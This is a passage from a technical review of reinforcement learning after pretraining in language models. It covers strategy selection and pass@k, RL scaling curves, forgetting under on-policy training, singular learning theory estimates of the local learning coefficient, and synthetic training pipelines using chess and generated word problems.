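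Before a Qwen model was trained on both mathematics and code, it solved one programming problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and at least one of the correct programs used an efficient sorting method. After training, it solved the problem in none, and every program it wrote exceeded the time limit. This drop is too large to be sampling noise, but the model's pass@1 on the whole CodeContests benchmark rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

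Cheng and colleagues also examined the strategies directly. For each of 240 questions, they collected 16 answers from Qwen before mathematics training and 16 after, and used another language model to group the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These methods may not have been new, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time would be absent from 16 samples 44% of the time.

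These results fit the theory but do not test it strictly. The experiments did not measure the feature overlaps or include advance predictions of which strategies should survive. Without those quantities, the theory is compatible with a gain or a loss on almost any benchmark. It does show that reweighting existing strategies can produce either outcome, so broader coverage alone is not evidence that a model has learned a new strategy.

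### Deriving reinforcement learning scaling curves

The same model also describes how performance grows with reinforcement learning compute. The derivation considers a single training prompt and assumes that the model being trained already executes every valid strategy equally well, so training changes only how often it selects each strategy. The combined probability of the valid strategies then follows the two-answer equation, p²(1 − p)², apart from a constant and a small KL correction.

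Over a limited range, the solution is close to both a straight line in the logarithm of compute and the sigmoid law that other researchers have fitted to such runs. Cheng and colleagues prove that the error of either approximation shrinks with the square of the range. They state in the main text that their error bounds stay below 1% for ranges of up to 30 percentage points, but an appendix example with a 30-point range gives 4.9% for the sigmoid and 1.75% for the line.

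They tested both curves by fitting them to the first 200 steps of two Qwen runs and then continuing the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the line, while the run that included code levelled off, as the sigmoid predicts. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and less so for coding and planning. Since both curves had fitted the early data almost equally well, the derivation explains why either can work over a short range but not which will be more accurate over a longer one.

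### Why on-policy training forgets less

Training a model on its own answers can also affect how much it forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT and reinforcement learning on a robot task and on mathematics, science and tool-use tasks for a language model with 3 billion weights. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities, even without a KL penalty.

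Their explanation starts from the fact that a task often has many correct policies. Let A, B and C again have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with both B and C correct. Conditioning the base policy on success gives B a probability of two-thirds and C one-third. This policy has the smallest KL divergence from the base of all policies that always succeed, at 1.20. SFT on demonstrations that always give C leads to a divergence of 2.30. By the paper's theorem, policy gradient converges to the closest successful policy when the set of outputs is finite, the reward is 0 or 1, and the set of available policies is convex.

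The proof idea is to alternate between two exact projections, one onto the successful policies and one back onto the policies the model can represent. Ordinary gradient steps on separate logits, however, favour B over C. By the time success reaches 99%, B makes up about 93% of the correct answers instead of 67%, and the divergence from the base is 1.35, compared with a minimum of 1.14 at that success rate. In Cheng and colleagues' model, the policy without a KL penalty likewise collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. The policy thus stays fairly close to the base but loses variety among its correct answers, which may contribute to the falls in pass@k.

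Shenfeld and colleagues tested the link between KL divergence and forgetting with a small image classifier. They pretrained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones, accepting any digit of the right parity as correct. The KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while changes in the weights explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

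SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning when its labels followed the closest successful policy. In a separate comparison on the science task, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like full reinforcement learning, while a method that used wrong answers from an external model behaved like SFT. So the source of the data seems to be the important factor, not the penalty on wrong answers.

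The theorem is about minimising KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is the base policy, but the best predictor of forgetting in the measurements was the reverse divergence, KL(π₀‖π). Shenfeld and colleagues also say they have no mechanism to explain why a shift on the new task would damage performance on old ones. Feature overlap is one candidate, but forgetting would then depend on which tasks share features as well as on the size of the shift.

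Reinforcement learning still causes some forgetting. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered Qwen's score on following instructions from 66.2 to 59.6, and its score on WildGuardTest, a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, from 74.0 to 66.3. SFT on mathematics lowered the same scores to 22.0 and 24.5, but SFT used a learning rate 50 times higher and demonstrations from another model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. In the extended Olmo run, however, safety scores rose during reinforcement learning on a broader set of prompts.

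### Frozen features, exact rewards and single turns

The strategy-selection theorem assumes that the overlap between prompts, c, is set before training and stays constant. In a network that learns features, training on one prompt can make others more or less similar to it, so c would change during training. The estimate of 27 units instead of nearly 1,000 depends on c staying at 1. The gradient-descent results on coverage also assume fixed features, and no result here shows how much the predictions would shift if the features changed.

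These proofs also assume exact rewards. Random mistakes by a checker would mostly slow learning. In the two-answer model, wrongly accepting a random tenth of wrong answers reduces the policy gradient by 10%. Systematic mistakes are worse. Suppose the checker always accepts one particular wrong answer that starts with probability 0.01, while the correct answer starts at 0.001. Even the policy closest to the starting one that gets a perfect measured reward keeps this ten-to-one ratio, so it is right only 9% of the time. Ordinary policy gradient would favour the wrong answer still more.

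Some models also leave out sampling. In Javanmard and colleagues' regression model, the gradient is useful even when every answer is wrong, so the long wait for a first success cannot occur.

Tasks with several turns make that wait longer. If a task takes ten actions and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. Training with a single reward at the end therefore starts from a success probability of p = 0.001, whereas training with a separate reward for each action would start from p = 0.5. The model's actions also determine what it sees next, so both its inputs and its answers depend on the policy. The theorems on coverage, strategy selection and forgetting all assume a fixed distribution of prompts.

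## Loss-landscape geometry and singular learning theory after pretraining

Most of the models above follow a policy or its weights step by step, and several freeze the network's features to make the mathematics tractable. Singular learning theory (SLT), which Sumio Watanabe built on algebraic geometry, instead ranks solutions by how well they fit the data and by how many nearby weight settings fit almost as well. It allows features to change freely, but it describes an idealized learner, not gradient descent.

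### Why networks are singular models

In a regular statistical model, each setting of the parameters gives a different function. Neural networks are singular, which means that many settings of the weights compute the same function. In a deep linear network, for example, a mode has strength a = w₁w₂, so doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the strength unchanged.

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how tightly the data constrain the weights around a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. As ε approaches zero,

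V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant, and a logarithmic factor sometimes appears as well. Suppose that moving a single weight by w raises the loss by w². The loss then stays within ε over an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises by w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. A weight with no effect adds nothing. A regular model with d weights has λ = d/2, while the two weights of a learned mode have a joint λ of 1/2, because only their product matters.

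In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) interpret the LLC, λ, as a number of bits. Halving the permitted rise in loss divides the volume of nearby parameters within that limit by 2^λ, which is 32 when λ is 5 and about 34 million when λ is 25. SLT therefore treats a solution with a low LLC as simple.

A more familiar measure of complexity counts the directions in which the loss curves at the solution. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, proved that this count is at most 2λ. It can be smaller, as in the w⁴ case, where the curvature is zero but λ is not. They note that only experiments had previously connected the LLC to performance on new data. Their bound on that performance assumes that some setting of the weights predicts as well as any function could.

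### Free energy and the switch between solutions

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over weights and multiplies the density at each setting by the probability which that setting gave to the data. After n examples with average loss L, this factor is exp(−nL). The resulting distribution is the posterior, and the probability it gives to the region around a solution is proportional to e^(−F). The free energy F has the leading terms

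F = nL + λ log n

The second term comes from the volume of parameter settings that remain competitive with the solution after n examples. Their loss must be within about 1/n of the solution's, and their volume is about n^(−λ).

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.08 and λ = 25. The learner prefers whichever has the lower free energy:

| Examples | F, simple solution | F, complex solution |
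|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 252.7 |
| 9,100 | 955.6 | 955.9 |
| 20,000 | 2,049.5 | 1,847.6 |

The favoured solution changes from the simple one to the complex one near n = 9,100, where n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss, 20/0.02 = 1,000. The switch is abrupt: at 8,700 examples the odds favour the simple solution by about 1,600 to 1, and at 9,500 they favour the complex one by about 900 to 1. The formula omits smaller terms, including the effect of the prior. If the omitted terms differed by 10 between the two solutions, the switch would move by roughly 560 examples.

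When two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC wins. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, apply this to grokking, in which a network memorises its training data early and much later begins, quite suddenly, to get new examples right. Their network adds numbers modulo a prime p. It has d = 2p inputs, p outputs and K hidden units that square their input. At a typical exact solution,

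λ = K(d + p − 1)/2

Each hidden unit has d + p weights, but changes along one direction leave the output unchanged because larger input weights can offset smaller output weights. With p = 5 and K = 3, the network has 45 weights and λ is 21. A solution that needs only two distinct units has λ = 14, so it has higher posterior probability if it fits equally well. Grokking is then a move to a lower LLC at nearly constant loss, whereas the switch in the table is a move to a higher LLC that is outweighed by the drop in loss.

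### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Exact values of λ are rare. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, observes that even networks with one hidden layer have exact formulas only in special cases, and derives upper bounds for a wider class. For larger models, researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near the trained weights w*. In the basic method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, each step changes the weights by

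Δw = (s/2) [−nβ ∇L(w) − γ(w − w*)] + √s × random noise

The gradient term moves the weights downhill, the γ term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise pushes them away. The step size is s, and β reduces the influence of the loss. The theory suggests β = 1/log n. The estimate is nβ times the average loss of the sampled weights minus the loss at w*, with the subtraction done first. If nβ is 100 and the average loss is 0.15 higher than the loss at w*, the estimate is 15.

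No proof guarantees that this sampler works in a deep network. Existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows away from a solution, and Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, showed that deep linear networks exceed that limit. They therefore tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, whose exact LLC is known. Every sampler gave correct estimates on average at some step sizes, but many of the basic sampler's runs at those step sizes diverged. A version that rescales each weight's step by recent gradient sizes, as Adam does, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and failed visibly when the step size was too large.

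The errors also depended on the kind of solution. At the most degenerate solutions, the basic sampler consistently underestimated the true value. At more typical ones, it was accurate and the rescaled version overestimated. The tests at typical solutions used networks of only about 10,000 weights, because the exact calculation takes too much computation for larger ones. For a real transformer, Hitchcock and Hoogland could check only whether the estimates were stable, since nobody knows the true value.

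How far the samples may travel is a separate problem. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the estimate for a quadratic loss. A direction with curvature μ contributes

½ × nβr²μ / (1 + nβr²μ)

where r is the typical distance that the pull towards w* allows. With nβ = 100 and μ = 1, the contribution is 0.45 when r is 0.3 and 0.04 when r is 0.03, although the true value is 0.5 in both cases. In Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion weights, Ji and colleagues found that standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. Settings strict enough to preserve the predictions mostly reflected the pull itself. They concluded that a sampler needs an explicit boundary, inside which the predictions stay the same.

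### Stages in pretraining

The main evidence that the LLC tracks learning comes from pretraining small transformers. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout training and used its changes to divide the run into stages. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists the five stages they found in a language model. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer common patterns. It then developed attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) that look at the previous token, and after those, induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it. Hoogland and colleagues could not determine the main change in the fifth stage. The LLC can evidently reveal a change before anyone knows what it is, but these were small models trained with one objective on fixed data.

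### Regret in place of loss

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning. They replace the loss with the regret, the gap between the best achievable expected reward and the expected reward of the current policy:

G(w) = R_max − R(w)

The posterior density of a policy with weights w is then proportional to the prior times exp(−nGₙ(w)), where Gₙ(w) is the policy's regret estimated from n trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions).

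Other policies collected those trajectories, so to estimate a candidate policy's regret, Elliott and colleagues weight each trajectory by its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. Suppose the old policy took two actions with probability 0.5 each, and the candidate would take them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9. The weight is then 0.72/0.25, or 2.88. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the calculation needs only the policies' action probabilities. The estimate is correct on average as long as the policies that supplied the data could have produced every trajectory the candidate can.

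The main theorem says that the posterior around a solution again follows a free energy formula, with regret in place of loss:

F = nGₙ + λ log n

Here λ is the LLC of the regret function. The theorem requires that no trajectory receives more reward than the best policy receives on average from the same starting point. A game with random rewards violates this condition because a lucky run can beat the average. Mathematics problems with a fixed answer checker come closer to meeting it, because the same answer always receives the same reward and no answer receives more than a correct one. The condition also assumes that some setting of the weights gives an optimal policy. A softmax policy can approach but never reach certainty, so most networks satisfy this assumption only approximately.

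For solutions that are locally but not globally optimal, the theorem requires a further condition on the variance of the estimate, which has to be verified case by case. The plateaus of a training run are such solutions, so the condition applies to them.

The theorem allows every trajectory to come from a different policy, but it also treats the sequence of policies as given and the trajectories as independent. In real training, earlier trajectories determine later policies, so the trajectories are not independent. Long answers also cause a practical problem, because a handful of them would dominate the estimate. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, about the average length in the Olmo run, a candidate that makes each token 1% more likely gives the answer a weight of about 10⁴³.

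### Opposing staircases in a gridworld

The theory suggests that reinforcement learning should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, with the LLC rising whenever the regret drops. Elliott and colleagues tested this with a simulated mouse that must reach a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The reward for reaching it is 1, reduced slightly for every step. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. They trained a 15-layer convolutional network with the plain policy gradient. The environment has only 14,520 states, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

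The policy went through three phases, with long plateaus and fairly sudden transitions. At first the mouse moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Then it headed for the top-left corner and passed through the cheese if that lay on the way. In the last phase it took a shortest path to the cheese. Across 25 independently trained models, the average LLC estimates were:

| Phase | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
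|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| To the corner, via the cheese if possible | 126 | 47 |
| Straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret fell in steps while the LLC rose in steps. Later in the last phase, the LLC drifted down in every run, although the policy barely changed. This fits the preference for simpler solutions at equal regret.

Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for these 25 models so that as many runs as possible would show two transitions. In other settings, with longer-term rewards or more episodes with the cheese in a random place, some or all runs skipped the middle phase. Plateaus followed by sudden drops are also weak evidence for a Bayesian account, since the mode equation for deep linear networks produces them without a posterior. The Bayesian account's prediction that the LLC would rise is more specific, and the LLC did rise.

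Taken at face value, the estimates also show how the posterior could favour an unwanted policy. The last two phases differ in λ by about 202. After 100,000 trajectories, n/log n is about 8,690, so the posterior would still favour the corner-seeking policy unless the better one lowered the regret by more than 0.023. Elliott and colleagues suggest that this may explain goal misgeneralization, in which an agent pursues a simpler goal that usually agreed with the intended one during training. But this comparison depends on the arbitrary scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward would leave the task unchanged, yet it would double the regret gap and reduce the required number of trajectories by slightly more than half.

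### Where gradient descent and the posterior part ways

The free energy formula for reinforcement learning is a theorem about the posterior, but the staircases were observed under gradient descent, and Elliott and colleagues call the relationship between the two an open challenge. They count n as the number of trajectories the trainer has processed so far, which turns a statement about the amount of data into one about training time. Cullen and colleagues reject that step for grokking, where the transition happens even though the dataset stays fixed. In their account, the LLC determines which solution the posterior prefers, while the optimizer determines whether and when the network reaches it. They do cite results that approximate noisy gradient descent with a constant learning rate as sampling from a posterior, which gives some theoretical support for connecting the formula to training.

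The policy gradient and the posterior clearly behave differently when a model hardly ever succeeds. Suppose A, B and C again have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, B is correct, and all eight sampled answers are A. The plain policy gradient makes no update, but the failures still change the posterior. A candidate that gives A a probability of 0.35 has an estimated regret of 0.5, compared with 1 for the current model, so the posterior favours it by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, before the prior is taken into account. The theory therefore has no equivalent of the long wait for a first success in policy-gradient training.

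The theory also has a gap when training happens in stages, because a Bayesian posterior depends on which data the learner has seen but not on their order. If B follows the prompt in 30% of a million pretraining texts and in all of 1,000 demonstrations, pooling the data gives B a probability of 0.3007, whereas SFT on the demonstrations alone would push that probability towards 1. A Bayesian account could instead start each stage from a new prior centred on the previous checkpoint, much like the pull towards w* in the sampler, but researchers would have to choose the prior's strength because the theory doesn't specify it.

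### Measurements after pretraining

Ji and colleagues cite applications of these methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a 9-billion-weight reward model, a model that scores answers for use in training. There appear to be few, if any, published LLC estimates for language models after SFT, preference optimization or RLVR. The evidence for reinforcement learning still comes from a toy environment in which a mouse moves around a grid.

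The compute required is probably not the only reason. The LLC depends on both the weights and the loss function, so one checkpoint has different values for pretraining text, demonstrations and regret. A curve across stages would jump at each stage boundary unless it used one loss throughout. The definition also assumes the checkpoint is at a local minimum, and a model usually is not at one after a short run of reinforcement learning. The sampler can then drift to weights with a lower loss. With nβ = 30, samples whose average loss is 0.02 below the checkpoint's would give an LLC estimate of −0.6, even though the true LLC cannot be negative.

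Ji and colleagues avoid this by measuring the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which is zero at the checkpoint and cannot be lower anywhere else. The same approach could work at any stage. It would describe how tightly the current behaviour constrains the weights, but no longer the objective that training was optimising.

### Choosing data to shape a network

A susceptibility measures how some property of the posterior responds to a small change in the training data. For an attention head, the property is usually the average rise in loss when only that head's weights vary. Researchers can compute the susceptibility without retraining the model, because it equals the negative covariance, over the sampled weights, between that rise and the loss on the added data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) computes one susceptibility per attention head for each of 780,000 pairs of a context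 and a next token.

Wang and Murfet run the calculation in reverse to choose data that should produce a wanted structure, which they call patterning. If h describes the mixture of data and μ the measured properties, then for small changes

dμ = χ dh

where χ is the matrix of susceptibilities. The smallest data change that should produce a target change in μ comes from the pseudoinverse of χ, which undoes the matrix as far as possible. Suppose one structure responds to its matching data pattern with strength 2 and another with strength 0.1. Changing each property by 0.1 takes a data shift of 0.05 for the strong structure and 1 for the weak one. A shift that large may be well outside the range in which the linear formula holds. If a structure does not respond to any of the available data, no reweighting can produce it.

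Wang and Murfet tested this on a language model with 3 million parameters. Giving more weight to tokens with the relevant pattern made the induction circuit form earlier, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. They also trained a transformer to classify strings of brackets, using data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule requires correct nesting, and the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so "))((" satisfies only the second. They searched for examples that would raise the LLC of the unwanted rule relative to the other, and found strings that nearly satisfied one of the rules. Retraining with a suitably altered mixture changed the share of models that learned each rule.

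Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the same conclusion outside language in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. They trained a transformer with 15 million weights on grids in which a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. A susceptibility restricted to sites that had to be occupied for the path to exist indicated that models would learn this rule better from sparser grids. New models trained on data weighted towards sparse grids did learn it faster. The unrestricted susceptibility mainly reflected how well the model fitted different densities, so the method depended on knowing which predictions to examine.

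These forecasts of the effect of a data change were correct. They also support applying posterior calculations to networks trained by gradient descent, a step that Wang and Murfet describe as a hypothesis, not a theorem. But all the interventions took place at the start of training, whereas SFT starts from existing circuits. In RLVR, a developer can choose the prompts but not the answers. Elliott and colleagues suggest computing susceptibilities to changes in the reward or the starting states, which would be the natural counterpart for reinforcement learning.

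### Complexity without content

Even a perfect LLC estimate would not reveal what a network has learned. If we reflect the gridworld so that the cheese tends to be near the bottom-right corner, and reflect the network's filters to match, the new agent has the same regret and LLC as the old one but heads for the opposite corner. We therefore cannot identify the agent's goal from an LLC of 126. Susceptibilities are more informative because they connect parts of the network to particular data, but a person still has to interpret the pattern.

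Ji and colleagues tested how closely this geometry follows a known mechanism. They used interventions to identify a circuit in Pythia-1B that matches closing brackets to opening ones, then measured the geometry of all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks at 154 pretraining checkpoints. Changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in its causal effect on the predictions (median rank correlation 0.51), but much of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A count of constrained directions, the quantity closest to the LLC, was more specific to individual components and tracked causal changes across all components. However, it did not track the growth of a circuit component after it had formed, so a developer who watched only the geometry could miss a mechanism that was becoming more important.

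## Small synthetic pipelines as controlled experiments

Several of the geometry experiments used bracket strings or grids generated by a program, so the researchers knew which rule the data followed. Researchers can study a whole training sequence the same way, by generating data from known rules, training small models through every stage, and changing one factor at a time.

### What a generator lets researchers control

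Suppose a language model starts to solve a type of problem only after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have taught the skill, or the pretraining text may have contained a few thousand examples that the model could not yet use reliably. The second explanation is very hard to rule out when the pretraining text is trillions of tokens from the web. With generated data, researchers can remove every such example from pretraining, repeat the run, and see whether reinforcement learning still produces the skill.

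With an ordinary language model, researchers can at least vary when a later stage begins. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) starts from intermediate pretraining checkpoints and compares reinforcement learning alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning. This isolates the effect of the objective but leaves the corpus unchanged.

The method comes from work on pretraining alone, mainly a series of papers by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Yuanzhi Li and others. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) compares it to using frictionless planes in physics. Each of his five tasks isolates one skill. In one, the model reads an expression such as "+ * 4 7 − 2 5", which means (4 × 7) + (2 − 5), and must give the result modulo 23, here 2, without writing any intermediate steps. Adding operations makes the task harder. Ordinary benchmarks are too noisy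 to compare models at the scale most academics can afford. For a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, a new random initialization or data order can change accuracy by 2 to 4 points, as much as many reported gains.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) uses Allen-Zhu's tasks in this way. It keeps the task, tokenizer, model, optimizer and training procedure fixed and changes only how often problems of each difficulty occur, so any systematic change in the loss curve must come from the mix of difficulties.

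### Chess as a complete pipeline

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues) extended the method to a sequence of pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning, using chess in place of language. The data are only partly synthetic, because people played the games. But the rules are fixed, the vocabulary has 81 tokens, and a chess engine can grade every move.

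Pretraining used up to 52 billion tokens of human games. For SFT, the team used a pretrained model with 200 million weights to sample continuations of 33,000 puzzles. The team arranged each puzzle's continuations as a tree, wrote out the branches one after another as a reasoning trace, and added the best continuation as the answer. The fine-tuned models therefore list candidate continuations, using only chess moves, before choosing one.

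Reinforcement learning used another set of about 62,000 puzzles. The model received a reward of 1 if every move in its solution was correct and 0 otherwise. To keep the stages separate, the pretraining data excluded every game that passed through a position in the puzzle sets.

The team pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights. It then ran reinforcement learning on four of these sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million weights), starting from several pretraining checkpoints of each. This gave 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

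### A joint law for two stages

Shen and colleagues fitted one formula to all 36 runs:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) (log₁₀ C − 20)

R is the pass@1 score on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, L is the pretraining loss on held-out games, N is the number of weights, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the reinforcement learning compute in arithmetic operations. The formula says that each tenfold increase in C adds the same amount, g, to the score. When C is 10²⁰, the second term vanishes and the score depends only on the pretraining loss:

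f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 e^(−12.85 L)

A model with a pretraining loss of 0.55 should then solve about 14% of the puzzles, and one with a loss of 0.50 about 24%.

The slope g grows with the logarithms of T and N. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens adds between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Making the model ten times as large adds between 0.4 and 1.4 points to that gain. With more pretraining data, the model therefore reaches a higher score at a given amount of reinforcement learning and also improves faster as that amount increases.

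The ranking of the models followed pretraining loss more closely as reinforcement learning went on, with the rank correlation rising from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ operations to 0.99 at 10²⁰. In experiments by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, by contrast, some benchmark rankings reversed during post-training. The chess models were probably easier to rank by pretraining loss because they all learned from the same kind of games and differed only in size and amount of data. Two language models with different data mixtures can have the same loss for different reasons.

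Shen and colleagues tested the law by leaving out one run, fitting the formula to the other 35, and predicting the missing curve. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point when they used the measured pretraining loss and 1.9 points when they also had to predict that loss from N and T. When they left out every run with 680 million weights, the error for those runs was 4.8 points.

These errors are small compared with the differences between models, but not compared with the change during one run. When the team also had to predict the pretraining loss, the law described the median run worse than a flat line at that run's average. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to runs that hardly improved, for which even a tiny error looks bad. Still, the law seems to predict the level a run reaches better than the path it takes. As in Cheng and colleagues' derivation, the straight line in log C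 holds only over a limited range.

### How to divide the compute

With a fixed compute budget, a longer pretraining run leaves less compute for reinforcement learning. For the model with 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. At small budgets, the pretrained model was so weak that starting reinforcement learning early was not worthwhile, while at larger budgets, further pretraining brought diminishing returns. In the fitted law, the best share also rises with model size, from about 20% for 50 million weights to 28% for 680 million, although many splits near the best one score almost as well.

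This result applies to pass@1. For pass@16, reinforcement learning hardly helped the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse, so more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

The percentages themselves are unlikely to hold for language, because the best split depends on how quickly pretraining lowers the loss. In chess, the part of the loss that more data can remove shrinks as T^(−0.68), so doubling the data removes 38% of it. Shen and colleagues cite an exponent of about 0.28 for language, where doubling the data would remove only 18%.

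### What happened to individual moves

Chess positions have few legal moves, so Shen and colleagues could compare the whole policy before and after reinforcement learning. One simple hypothesis is that reinforcement learning only sharpens the policy, raising every move's probability to the same power α and rescaling. With α = 2, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. This sharpening never changes the ranking of the moves.

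For a model with 50 million weights, the best single value of α after 750 steps was 1.35, but it accounted for only 17% of the difference between the two policies. The rest depended on the position. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened a correct move that was already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three. It also more often strengthened the model's most probable wrong move while the correct one stayed outside the top three, which helps explain why pass@16 barely improved.

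A model can still produce a move that has a probability below 5%. A move with a probability of 4%, for example, appears at least once in 16 attempts 48% of the time. These promotions are therefore compatible with the view that reinforcement learning works with what a model already produces.

SFT had often flattened the model's distribution over moves rather than sharpening it. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. SFT spread the probability over many candidates, and reinforcement learning then made the correct move the most likely. This is only one puzzle, but it shows how SFT could prepare a model for reinforcement learning without making its first choice correct.

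### Word problems built from graphs

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, had tighter control over what their models learned in pretraining. Their generator draws a graph of quantities, each of which depends on others through addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and then turns the graph into a word problem. For example, a zoo might have 4 lions and twice as many elephants, and the problem asks how many animals there are. The answer, 4 + 2 × 4 = 12, takes two operations. The same graph could describe teachers in a school, so the researchers can vary the difficulty and the setting separately.

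They trained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of such problems. An answer counted as correct only if the final number and every intermediate step were right. They used no separate SFT stage, because the pretraining data already consisted of problems with worked solutions.

In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Zhang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of difficulty:

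| Operations in the reinforcement learning problems | Base model | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 | Already solves them | Levelled off |
| 9 to 12 | Solves some | Rose clearly |
| 11 to 14 | Solves a few within 128 attempts | Rose clearly |
| 17 to 20 | Almost never solves them | Levelled off |

On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range it trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42%. The failure of training on the hardest range matches the long wait for a first success in the two-answer equation. Training on 11 to 14 operations avoids that wait and still improves performance on the harder problems. In Cheng and colleagues' model, easier prompts can also improve performance on harder ones.

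Zhang and colleagues argue that this explains why studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. Studies that found no gain at large k used tasks that pretraining had covered well, while studies that found gains used tasks that it had not covered well. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can place a problem from a natural benchmark on the same scale of operations.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of harder problems in pretraining but always used problems with 11 to 14 operations for reinforcement learning. More hard problems in pretraining always improved the final model. But the gain from reinforcement learning itself was largest when only 20% of the pretraining problems came from the hardest part of the range, at more than 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

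### How much exposure a skill needs

The second set of experiments asked whether a model could carry a skill into an unfamiliar setting. Pretraining contained problems of every difficulty in a common setting, the zoo, and very few in a rare one, the school. The researchers varied how many school problems the model saw in each stage:

| School problems in pretraining | School problems in reinforcement learning | Success on school problems after training |
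|---|---|---|
| None or 0.1%, all with 2 operations | 50% | No transfer |
| 1% or more, all with 2 operations | 50% | Yes, even with 20 operations |
| 1%, all with 2 operations | 0 to 1% | Little transfer |
| 1%, all with 2 operations | 10% | Pass@128 rose by over 76 points |
| 0.1%, with 2 to 20 operations | None | Substantial transfer |

The first two rows support the paper's main claim, that reinforcement learning needs pretraining to have included a small amount of relevant data. Zhang and colleagues recommend that basic skills in rare domains make up about 1% of the pretraining data.

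The last row makes that figure hard to apply as a rule, because an exposure of 0.1% was too little when the school problems were all simple but enough when they covered every difficulty. The experiments also cannot separate the effect of the data's share from the effect of its amount, because every corpus had 10 billion tokens. One per cent of that is 100 million tokens, whereas 1% of the Olmo 3 corpus would be 59 billion. If the number of examples matters rather than their share, a large corpus would need a far smaller share.

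The second row also shows the model composing skills. During pretraining it saw only two-operation problems about schools, yet after reinforcement learning it could solve school problems with ten times as many operations. Its correct solutions mostly reproduced structures from the zoo problems when the problems were easier, but more of the structures were new when the problems were harder.

Yuan and colleagues tested composition more directly in 2025 with a synthetic task in which a model must apply one function to the output of another. According to Zhang and colleagues, models trained with reinforcement learning could handle combinations that were absent from training and that the base model could not solve. Both results concern skills that combine by a simple rule, so neither shows that a model would combine, for example, knowledge of chemistry with a habit of checking its sources.

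### Mid-training and rewards for the steps

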